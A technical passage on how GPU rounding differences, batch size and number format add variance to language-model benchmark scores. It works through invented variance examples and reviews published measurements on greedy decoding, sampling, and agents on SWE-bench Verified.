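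Now suppose the 20 questions flip together, so that half of the configurations get all 20 right and the other half get all 20 wrong. Each question is as unstable as before, but a run now scores either 75% or 65%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.1 or 3.4 points, depending on the run, while the full standard error is 5.9 points. The marks from a single run are not enough to distinguish this case from the previous one.

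According to an appendix in Wang, the variance of the score between runs on the same questions equals the average variance per question divided by $N$ only if the noise acts independently on each question. Wang notes that the random draws that select tokens meet this condition, but the random seed used to train a model does not, because one training run affects all the model's answers. A configuration resembles a training seed in that the evaluator chooses it once for the whole run, so it could also shift the answers together, but whether it does has to be measured. When Pape and colleagues switched off optimizations, the changes they saw had no consistent direction. This suggests that common shifts are small, but it does not rule out a shift for a particular model on a particular test.

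Many greedy answers can change between two batch sizes while the usual standard error of a single score remains correct, as long as the changes are independent across questions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect of batching on greedy outputs as big enough to invalidate a benchmark protocol that ignores it, but that claim is too broad for the error bar of a single score.

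### Three evaluations with invented numbers

How much the missing term matters depends heavily on the evaluation's design. The components in this example are invented. The mean score is 0.70.

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.118 | 34.4 points |
| Common shift | 0.00004 | 0.63 points |
| Question-specific shift | 0.002 | 4.5 points |
| Answer-sampling residual | 0.090 | 30.0 points |

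The components other than the common shift add up to 0.210, which matches 0.7 × 0.3. (Strictly, all four should add up to 0.21, but the excess of 0.00004 is too small to affect the results.)

First, the evaluator runs 200 questions once on one configuration. The usual standard error is √(0.21/200), or 3.24 points. Adding the variance of the common shift raises it to √(0.21/200 + 0.00004), or 3.30 points. The evaluator could leave numeric noise out of this error bar without misleading anyone.

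In the second case, the evaluator wants to know only how the model performs on these 200 questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and collects eight answers to each question on one configuration. The question term drops out because another evaluation would use the same questions, so the usual standard error is too large. The residual alone gives √(0.090/1,600), or 0.75 points. Adding the variance of the common shift and 0.002/200 for the question-specific shifts raises the standard error to 1.03 points, an increase of more than a third.

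The standard error of 0.75 points includes neither numeric term. All eight answers to a question come from the same configuration and share its question-specific shift, so the shift doesn't affect the differences among them. The warning about double counting applies when the evaluator computes the standard error from the spread between questions. Here the evaluator uses the spread between answers to the same question, so the question-specific term has to be added.

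Finally, the evaluator runs 10,000 questions once on one configuration, again treating them as a sample from a larger population. The usual standard error shrinks to 0.46 points, but the full standard error is 0.78 points. The table below breaks down the variance in each case, in squared percentage points.

| Source | 200 questions, one answer each | Same 200 questions fixed, eight answers each | 10,000 questions, one answer each |
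|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.90 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Common shift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Question-specific shift | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Residual | 4.50 | 0.56 | 0.090 |
| Total | 10.90 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Full standard error | 3.30 points | 1.03 points | 0.78 points |
| Without the missing numeric terms | 3.24 points | 0.75 points | 0.46 points |

The common shift adds 0.40 to the variance at every test size. It is hard to notice on the small test but accounts for about two thirds of the variance on the large one. With these components, it widens the standard error by 10% at about 1,100 questions and equals the rest of the variance at 5,250. More questions bring the standard error closer to 0.63 points, but it can't fall below that unless the evaluator adds configurations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval from the usual formula would contain the true score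 94.6% of the time with 200 questions, but only 75% of the time with 10,000.

A common shift therefore matters most on tests that look precise because they are large or because the evaluator has averaged many answers. A component's share of the variance of individual answers is a poor guide to its effect on these tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeated evaluations of reasoning models and strategies, attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of that variance to repeats. Its repeats do not isolate hardware, so this figure does not estimate numeric noise. But in the invented example, a common shift that makes up only 0.02% of the variance of a single answer dominates the error on 10,000 questions.

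### Greedy decoding and sampled answers

At temperature zero, only numeric noise can change a model's answer to a fixed question. When a configuration gives the same answer every time, the residual is zero, and extra answers per cell don't reduce the standard error. The question's expected score on that configuration is then either 0 or 1. A question that the model gets right on 70% of configurations has a variance of 0.21 from numeric noise alone.

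On a shared server, the batch size can change between questions in the same run, and some of the numeric noise then behaves like an ordinary residual. If the load varies quickly and irregularly during a run, this noise is likely to be nearly independent across questions, so the usual standard error accounts for it.

*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical agents, measures how unstable a model is when the relevant input does not change. At temperature zero, this instability fell to zero for three of four models running locally and to 0.027 for the fourth, phi3:mini. For gpt-oss-20b on a hosted service, it was 0.023. Variable load on the service could explain the gpt-oss-20b result, but phi3:mini was unstable while running locally, and five models are too few to establish a pattern.

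Repeated greedy runs also give no information about question variance. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature zero with different seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper rightly warns against using that figure as a confidence interval, because all three runs used the same questions.

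Above temperature zero, numeric noise changes the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. Test questions were run in batches of 2 to 16 alongside other randomly chosen questions, and token probabilities were compared only up to the point where the outputs diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably and by similar amounts across that range, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less.

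If rounding lowers the probability of a token from 0.50 to 0.49, two runs that share random numbers would select different tokens about 1% of the time. With independent random numbers, the runs would often select different tokens even if the arithmetic were identical, and their answers would probably differ too. The variance that numeric noise adds to the score comes from changes in the probability of a correct final answer. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time on one configuration and 72% on another, the variance between the two expected scores is 0.0001. The answer-sampling variance on either configuration is about 0.2, roughly two thousand times as large.

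The same rounding differences can therefore account for all of the variation on a question at temperature zero and almost none of it at temperature 0.7. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question variance was the larger part of the noise in comparisons between models at temperature 0.2, and answer-sampling variance was the larger part at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. This is consistent with Miller's warning about greedy decoding. That total does not include a common shift at any temperature. Sampling many answers to each question will not remove the shift, because every answer comes from the same slightly altered probabilities.

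## Measuring numeric noise when decoding is greedy

Once two configurations have passed the setup checks, only numeric noise can make their greedy answers differ, so the noise is easiest to measure in greedy runs. It also looks most alarming there, because a reasoning model's long answers are almost never identical across a dozen configurations. Scores change less than those differences in text suggest, and independent changes in the answers can shift a score by only a limited amount.

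### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A rounding difference changes a greedy answer when the top two tokens are nearly tied and the difference swaps their order. The model then generates the rest of its answer from the new token.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how this can change a result. They asked Qwen3-32B, working as an agent that could run commands, to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero agreed for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

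A simple formula gives a feel for the role of length. Suppose that each token has the same small chance $h$ of flipping between two configurations. The answers stay identical for $L$ tokens with probability $(1-h)^L$, so the chance that they have diverged by then is

$$D(L) = 1-(1-h)^L.$$

With $h = 0.001$, 39% of answers have diverged by 500 tokens and 99.995% by 10,000 tokens. With $h = 0.00001$, only 9.5% have diverged by 10,000 tokens.

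This is only a sketch, because near-ties are not evenly spread. In greedy runs by Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave diverging answers to 16 of the 30 problems in AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and the first difference came at token 22 on average. A constant $h$ can produce both figures only if the answers are about 50 tokens long, far too short for worked solutions to such problems. Some answers evidently contain a near-tie early on that changes the output, while others never do.

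### Four models on twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on greedy decoding. They tested four models. Two are reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama), which write out long chains of working before they answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly. They limited output to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

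The study tested each model on five benchmarks: AIME'24, MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. The twelve configurations were every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Each configuration ran in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always with vLLM as the engine. The table gives the MATH500 results, with standard deviations in percentage points of accuracy across the twelve runs. An answer counts as diverging if any of its twelve versions differs from the rest.

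| Model | Diverging, BF16 | Diverging, FP16 | Diverging, FP32 | SD, BF16 | SD, FP16 | SD, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| R1-Llama | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation was 9.15 points for R1-Qwen, 4.60 for R1-Llama, 1.71 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.92 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The R1-Qwen figure is the study's best-known result, and the abstract's description of it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is easy to misread as a range. The test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. R1-Qwen's six scores on A100s ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 correct answers.

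On the three LiveCodeBench sets, the BF16 standard deviations were between 1.2 and 2.3 points for the reasoning models and between 0.4 and 1.4 points for the others. In FP32, no model's standard deviation exceeded 0.8 points on any of the five tests, and on AIME'24 it was zero for all four models.

The reasoning models do not diverge much earlier than the others, but they have far more text left to write afterwards. On MATH500 in BF16, the first difference among the twelve answers came at token 65 on average for R1-Qwen and at token 104 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The length of R1-Qwen's answer to a given question varied across configurations with an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens on MATH500 and 9,190 on AIME'24, compared with 53 and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An evaluator who reports answer length or cost per question from one greedy run of a reasoning model should therefore be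 at least as careful as one who reports accuracy.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found similar divergence rates on MATH500 when only the GPU type changed and the random seed stayed the same. In BF16, answers diverged on 79.6% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B, 83.4% for Qwen3-4B and 93.0% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. On average, they diverged at tokens 106, 204 and 189, respectively. This is later than in most of Yuan and colleagues' results, partly because the paper compared two answers at a time, while Yuan and colleagues measured the first difference among twelve answers, which naturally comes sooner.

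Yuan and colleagues report that R1-Qwen's FP32 answers diverged on 2.2% of MATH500 questions (11 questions) in the main text, but 5.80% (29 questions) in the appendix. The appendix figure fits their data on answer length better. The standard deviation of length in FP32 averaged 139 tokens over all 500 questions, and a question whose answers never diverged contributes zero to that average. If 29 questions diverged, their standard deviations averaged about 2,400 tokens, which fits the 2,400 to 2,800 that the same calculation gives for this model on the LiveCodeBench sets. If only 11 diverged, the average was about 6,300. The 2.2% figure may come from a smaller set of configurations. However, the appendix is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and AIME'24, with a few diverging FP32 answers in one table and none in another.

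The study also looked for settings that increase or reduce the noise. On MATH500 in BF16, the standard deviation of R1-Qwen's top-token probability was 0.39 percentage points across A100 configurations and 0.36 across L40S configurations. It fell slightly with larger batches, from 0.38 points at a batch size of 8 to 0.34 at 32. Using four GPUs instead of two tended to increase the variation on L40S cards but not on A100s. These differences did not appear consistently in accuracy, so an evaluator can't expect steadier scores from choosing a particular GPU or batch size.

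### Length, near-ties and short answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarize their finding as "Reasoning models amplify the effect." Part of this claim is well supported, because longer answers have more chances to diverge and other work has also linked length to instability.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil and colleagues, 2024) repeated identical inputs under settings that users expect to be deterministic, and examined how instability relates to accuracy, input length and output length. Yuan and colleagues report that it found outputs became less consistent as they grew longer. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), accuracy across the study's five models and eight tasks varied by up to 15% between runs, and the gap between the best and worst cases reached 70%. Both figures are maxima, and the study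 did not isolate the effect of the arithmetic, as Yuan and colleagues' experiment did.

Answer length is also correlated with question difficulty. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers on six mathematics tests were more often wrong, even when they ended well before the output limit. The questions that draw long answers are therefore often ones that a model could get either right or wrong, so some of the correlation between length and instability would remain even if length itself had no effect.

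The rounding differences do not seem to be larger in reasoning models. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four models they tested, one of which was a reasoning model. They conclude that some models' scores are less stable because their answers are longer or contain more points where no token is clearly favored. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On A100s, the top token's probability varied more for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 than for R1-Qwen (0.53 against 0.39 points), yet Llama's accuracy varied slightly less across the twelve configurations.

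In contrast, repeated measurements in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) almost always agreed. The experiments ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 and asked it for short facts from a supplied text. Some answers were free-form and decoded greedily. Multiple-choice questions were scored by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so there was no generated text that could diverge. When Shepard repeated reference measurements in a separate launch, 385 of 388 items agreed in one experiment and all 11,900 in another. The three changes could move the score by at most 0.77 points, and only if they all went in the same direction.

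Shepard attributes the disagreements to near-ties and to the different order of addition on the A100 and RTX A6000 GPUs used in the experiments. The perfect agreement on 11,900 items might only mean that most of them ran on matching hardware both times. Even so, numeric noise is probably negligible on tests of this kind unless the evaluator cares about differences below one point.

### A ceiling on amplification

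Longer answers are more likely to diverge, but the resulting variance is bounded. If a model gets a question right on a fraction $p$ of configurations, its score on that question has variance $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Suppose the model is right half the time and two answers are unrelated once they diverge. The two scores will then differ in about 5% of pairs if 10% of pairs diverge, and in 50% if all pairs do. Once every answer diverges early, longer answers add no further variance unless they also change $p$.

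The FP16 results show this levelling off. FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer than BF16's, and on MATH500 the probability of the top token varied seven to eight times less. R1-Qwen's average divergence point moved from token 65 to token 395. But 86% of its answers still diverged, with thousands of tokens still to come in many cases, and its accuracy was no steadier than before. Across the five tests, the typical (median) FP16 standard deviation was 88% of the BF16 figure for the two reasoning models and 40% for the other two, whose shorter answers often ended before a near-tie could flip. (The scaling breaks down for FP32. Its steps are about 65,000 times finer than BF16's, and reducing $h$ by that factor would predict almost no divergence instead of about 6%.)

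For a whole test of $N$ questions with average score $\bar{p}$, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/N},$$

provided that the marks on different questions vary independently. This is the usual standard error again. Numeric noise reaches the ceiling only if every question is equally hard for the model, which leaves no question variance at all. On real tests, a model nearly always solves some questions and almost never solves others, so the spread should be smaller.

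A more realistic yardstick is the spread in a model's scores when it samples one random answer per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this on a single A100, with ten random seeds for AIME'24 and three for MATH500. They tested two of the same models, so the results can be compared directly. All values in the table are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model and test | Greedy, 12 configurations | Sampled, different seeds | Ceiling |
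|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| R1-Qwen, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The ceilings for R1-Qwen use its average greedy score on A100s, and those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use Hochlehnert and colleagues' averages. The sampled figure of 0.3 comes from three seeds, which are too few for a reliable estimate.

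R1-Qwen's standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 is right at the ceiling. If that were the true value, the model would have about the same chance of solving each of the 30 problems, which is hard to believe. Luck is a likelier explanation, since a standard deviation estimated from twelve runs is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. The six A100 runs alone gave 5.44 points. The sampled figure of 6.3 points is also statistically compatible with 9.15, given how few runs there are on each side. Changing the configuration under greedy decoding therefore seems to disturb R1-Qwen's AIME'24 score about as much as drawing a new random answer to every question. This is a large effect on a 30-question benchmark, but there is no evidence that it exceeds the effect of resampling.

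The ceiling also explains why the two types of model differ much more on AIME'24 than on MATH500. R1-Qwen's standard deviation is more than five times that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME'24, but only 1.25 times on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves about 12% of the AIME'24 problems, so most of its answers stay wrong however often they diverge. R1-Qwen solves nearly half, so far more of its marks can change. Comparing the two models on AIME'24 therefore mixes the effect of long answers with the effect of accuracy near the middle of the scale.

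### Shifts between GPU types and clusters

The spread could exceed the ceiling only if marks moved together, which would require a common shift. Yuan and colleagues report standard deviations across all twelve configurations and within each GPU type. These allow a rough check for such a shift, because they imply how far apart the A100 and L40S averages must have been. On MATH500 in BF16, the gap was about half a point or less for each of the four models, within roughly one standard error of zero. On AIME'24, R1-Qwen's two averages differed by about 5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points.

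The results therefore show no sign of a common shift between these two GPU types, but with six runs on each, a shift of half a point could easily go undetected. A shift of that size would still matter on a very large test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report larger gaps between machines. They ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPU types and memory, and AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and up to 6 for R1-Qwen. These runs sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8. If each score is an average over ten seeds, the study's default for this test, random sampling alone would typically produce a gap between the highest and lowest of five averages of about 4.6 points for R1-Qwen and 3.4 to 5.7 points for the OpenRS models, depending on the version. The observed gaps are somewhat larger, but they are also the largest the researchers found, so they are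 weak evidence that any cluster systematically raises or lowers scores.

The same study compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, on fixed hardware. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation scored 26.6% on AIME'24 with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Evaluators should run the setup checks before counting a gap like that as numeric noise.

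### Agents at temperature zero

An agent alternates between writing text and reading the results of its commands, often over many steps, so a single early token flip can change what it does later. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models larger than those in the mathematics experiments, Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview at 32 billion parameters each and Devstral-2 at 123 billion. They ran each model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with both their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. With each scaffold, each model attempted all the tasks ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature its developers suggest.

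| Model and scaffold | Mean score, temperature 0 | SD, temperature 0 | SD, suggested temperature | Ceiling at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
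| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 35.4% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The ceilings come from the same formula as before. All six standard deviations at temperature zero are below their ceilings, and none is smaller than its counterpart with sampling. With only ten runs each, the differences between the two temperature columns could be due to chance. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between runs. The median divergence point for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent was token 56 at temperature zero and token 5 at temperature 1.0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 32 instead of token 9. This delay hardly matters because the rest of each run is so much longer.

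Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variance. That could happen for outcomes without an upper limit, such as cost or the number of steps. The variance of a success rate has little room to grow, because for these agents it is already at 55% to 97% of its maximum.

Some of this variation comes from sources other than numeric noise. Commands can time out or return different results, and Mistral's hosted service, which ran Devstral-2, may have changed without the researchers seeing it. The other two models ran locally on vLLM, but batch sizes can vary there too because agents finish their steps at different times. The experiment therefore gives an upper estimate of numeric noise for agents in practice. To isolate the numeric noise, an evaluator would have to replay recorded command results or use batch-invariant kernels.

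Scores vary more between trials on smaller sets of tasks. *EnvPilot* (2026), which presents an agent for setting up software environments, reports three trials on 112 tasks with DeepSeek-V3-0324 at temperature zero. The success rates were 75.00%, 69.64% and 77.68%, with a standard deviation of 4.09 points against a ceiling of 4.1. A version of the agent without one of its modules had a standard deviation of 2.25 points. Three trials are too few to estimate either standard deviation precisely, and the paper mentions network delays as another possible cause of the variation. The variation does not undermine the paper's main comparison, because the full agent's worst trial beat the reduced version's best by more than 5 points.

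The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified varied about as much with greedy decoding as with sampling, and greedy decoding could lower them substantially. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym when the temperature went from 1.0 to zero.

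## Measuring numeric noise when answers are sampled

When a model samples its answers with fresh random draws in every run, numeric noise adds variance to the score only if it changes the model's chance of getting a question right, not if it merely changes which token a given random draw selects. The main published experiment on sampled answers mostly shows changes in which token is selected, although the paper presents its results as evidence of extra variance.

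### Six configurations at temperature 0.7

Yuan and colleagues tested the same four models as in their greedy experiments, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They used only A100 GPUs and varied the GPU count (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32), which gives six configurations for each number format. The models answered every AIME'24 question 16 times in one experiment and 64 times in another, and every MATH500 question 4 times. Each configuration's score is the average over all its answers, and the published standard deviations measure how much this score varied across the six configurations.

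On MATH500, the standard deviations were 0.32 to 0.60 percentage points in BF16, 0.15 to 0.34 in FP16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the spread largely reflects limited precision rather than the models' inherent variance. They add that researchers who sample in BF16 may need substantially more runs than with a more precise format to reach the same statistical confidence.

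They also acknowledge an exception. With 64 answers per AIME'24 question, R1-Qwen's score varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37 points), which they attribute to the small size of the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score also varied more in FP32 (0.78 points) than in BF16 (0.60 points) with 16 answers. Scores varied less in FP16 than in FP32 in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and experiment.

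### What answer sampling alone would produce

The paper gives no estimate of how much these scores would vary if the arithmetic were perfect, but other data make one possible. All six configurations answer the same questions, so question variance drops out. If every configuration uses its own random draws, answer sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}},$$

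for $N$ questions with $K$ answers to each. With an answer-sampling variance of 0.10, which is plausible for a model that solves about half of a hard test, 30 questions give 1.44 points at 16 answers and 0.72 points at 64.

Measured values are close to this guess. Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten sampled runs of R1-Qwen on AIME'24, with one answer per question, had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which implies a variance of about 0.12. Their figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct implies 0.03. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) reports the shares of problems that R1-Llama solved in at least a quarter, half, three quarters or all of 16 attempts. These shares imply a variance of about 0.11. They come from a different selection of problems, but R1-Llama's average score there is about 37%, not far from its 43% on AIME'24. The same paper gives 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fairly close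 to the 0.03 above.

The table compares the resulting predictions with the published AIME'24 standard deviations, all in percentage points. The prediction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is only an upper limit, calculated from its average score of about 4%.

| Model | Answers per question | Predicted from answer sampling alone | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen | 16 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
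| R1-Qwen | 64 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| R1-Llama | 16 | 1.5 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| R1-Llama | 64 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | at most 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | at most 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The BF16 values are about what ordinary answer sampling would give, or smaller. None of them calls for an additional source of variance.

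A standard deviation from six configurations is also very imprecise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. For R1-Qwen, that interval is 0.23 to 0.92 points in BF16, where the estimate is 0.37, and 0.46 to 1.81 points in FP32, where the estimate is 0.74. Chance could easily produce the exception that Yuan and colleagues try to explain. It could also explain why the twelve values for the two reasoning models differ from the prediction, since the interval for each value includes it.

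Pooling the two reasoning models and all three formats gives a steadier estimate of the standard deviation, which is 1.39 points with 16 answers and 0.67 points with 64. Quadrupling the number of answers should halve the part due to answer sampling and leave any lasting difference between configurations unchanged. The standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.06, so the best estimate of the lasting part is zero. But a rough 95% interval for that part extends to about 0.6 points, so these data can't rule out an effect that would matter on a large test.

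For comparison, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) evaluated three fixed versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME'24 with three seeds each, using 32 answers per question and a temperature of 0.6. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points. Pooling and rescaling them gives about 1.3 points at 16 answers per question and 0.7 at 64. Changing only the seed moved the score about as much as changing the batch size and GPU count did for the reasoning models. On AMC, a competition test with 83 questions, the same procedure gave standard deviations of 0.8 points for the original model and 0.2 for a trained version, which also shows how erratic an estimate from three runs is.

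### Why some FP32 scores did not vary at all

Answer sampling can't explain the zero variation between configurations. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.46% on AIME'24 in all six configurations with 16 answers per question, or 55 correct answers out of 480 each time. If each configuration had sampled its answers independently, the chance of getting 55 correct answers all six times would be about 1 in 200,000. With 64 answers per question, the model scored 11.25% in all six. On MATH500, it scored 74.85% on two GPUs and 74.80% on four, a difference of one answer in 2,000.

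The most likely explanation is that every configuration used the same random seeds. The paper doesn't specify how it set the seeds for these runs, but other scores fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in FP32 scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% on AIME'24 at the three batch sizes on two GPUs, and the same three values on four GPUs. R1-Llama's scores differed by up to 2 points between batch sizes, but by at most 0.4 points between GPU counts.

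Shared seeds do not explain all of the results. R1-Qwen's FP32 scores on AIME'24 vary about as much as they would with independent draws, although its greedy FP32 answers to the same questions never diverged. Something other than rounding may therefore have made the random draws differ. Yuan and colleagues mention that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is fixed. This could happen if an engine takes random numbers from a common stream and the set of requests running together changes. It is unclear why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was unaffected.

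Sharing seeds changes what the spread between configurations measures. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the answer-sampling residuals of two configurations that answer the same question with the same seed. In terms of the variance components introduced earlier, the expected variance of the score across configurations is then

$$\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_h^2}{N} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_e^2}{NK}.$$

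If the arithmetic is identical, the same seed gives the same answer, so $\rho$ is 1 and the last term disappears. If rounding makes the answers diverge early, $\rho$ falls towards 0 and the last term grows towards its full size. This divergence increases the spread between configurations even if no configuration changes the model's chance of success on any question.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time on every configuration. With shared seeds and identical arithmetic, two configurations always receive the same mark. If rounding differences make their answers diverge early enough to be unrelated, the marks agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but each mark still has a variance of 0.21. Numeric noise therefore prevents the seeds from reproducing an answer without adding to the uncertainty of a score based on fresh draws.

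The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suit this account well. Its short answers often finish before a rounding difference changes a token. In FP16, the variance between configurations was about a tenth of what independent sampling predicts, both with 16 answers and with 64. In FP32 it was zero. BF16 came closest to independent sampling. On MATH500, both reasoning models varied about three times as much in BF16 as in FP32, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce with six configurations on each side. (The published BF16 figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, 0.47 points, is impossible to check, because the paper's appendix repeats R1-Qwen's scores in that row.)

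Seed-matched runs can have a standard deviation of zero even when the score is imprecise. With new seeds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on 16 answers per question would typically change by about 0.8 points in either FP32 or BF16. Averaging the six FP32 runs does not reduce this variation because they contain the same answers, whereas averaging six runs with independently sampled answers would reduce it to about 0.3 points.

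BF16 therefore requires more runs only if the evaluator wants to reproduce a particular seeded result. Estimating the model's expected score takes about the same number of independent answers in either format, unless the configurations shift that score. Yuan and colleagues' advice for sampling still applies. They recommend doing several runs and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars.

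### How long a shared seed keeps two answers together

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how often rounding changes a sampled token. Its method is meant to let a customer check that a provider runs the advertised model. The customer recomputes the provider's output with the same seed and looks for tokens that a correct setup would not have produced.

Their method relies on the way vLLM and most other modern engines draw tokens. The engine adds a random number to every token's logit and picks the highest total:

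$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a random number drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution. The seed determines all the $g_i$, so two machines with the same seed can choose different tokens only if their logits differ. A rounding difference can change the choice when the two highest totals are nearly tied. At temperature zero the random part vanishes and the formula becomes greedy decoding, where near-ties have the same effect.

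Karvonen and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 chat prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in BF16 at temperature 1.0. The reference setup was a single H200 GPU running vLLM. The setups that should have been equivalent to it were an A100, four GPUs of either type under tensor parallelism, and Hugging Face's transformers library. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

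The 98% figure comes from giving the reference machine the provider's own text up to each token and comparing only the next choice, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. Two freely generated texts separate at the first mismatch, so they may agree on less than 98% of their tokens.

The published margins allow a rough estimate of how soon paired answers diverge. The margin is the amount by which the reference machine's preferred token outscores the provider's token, and it is zero when the two match. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the 99th percentile was zero to two decimal places in every equivalent setup, and the 99.9th percentile was between 0.12 and 0.23. Between 0.1% and 1% of tokens therefore changed noticeably. If mismatches were evenly spread, half of all answer pairs would diverge within about 70 tokens at the higher rate and 690 at the lower. Two short answers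 would have a fair chance of matching throughout, but almost no pair of 10,000-token solutions would match.

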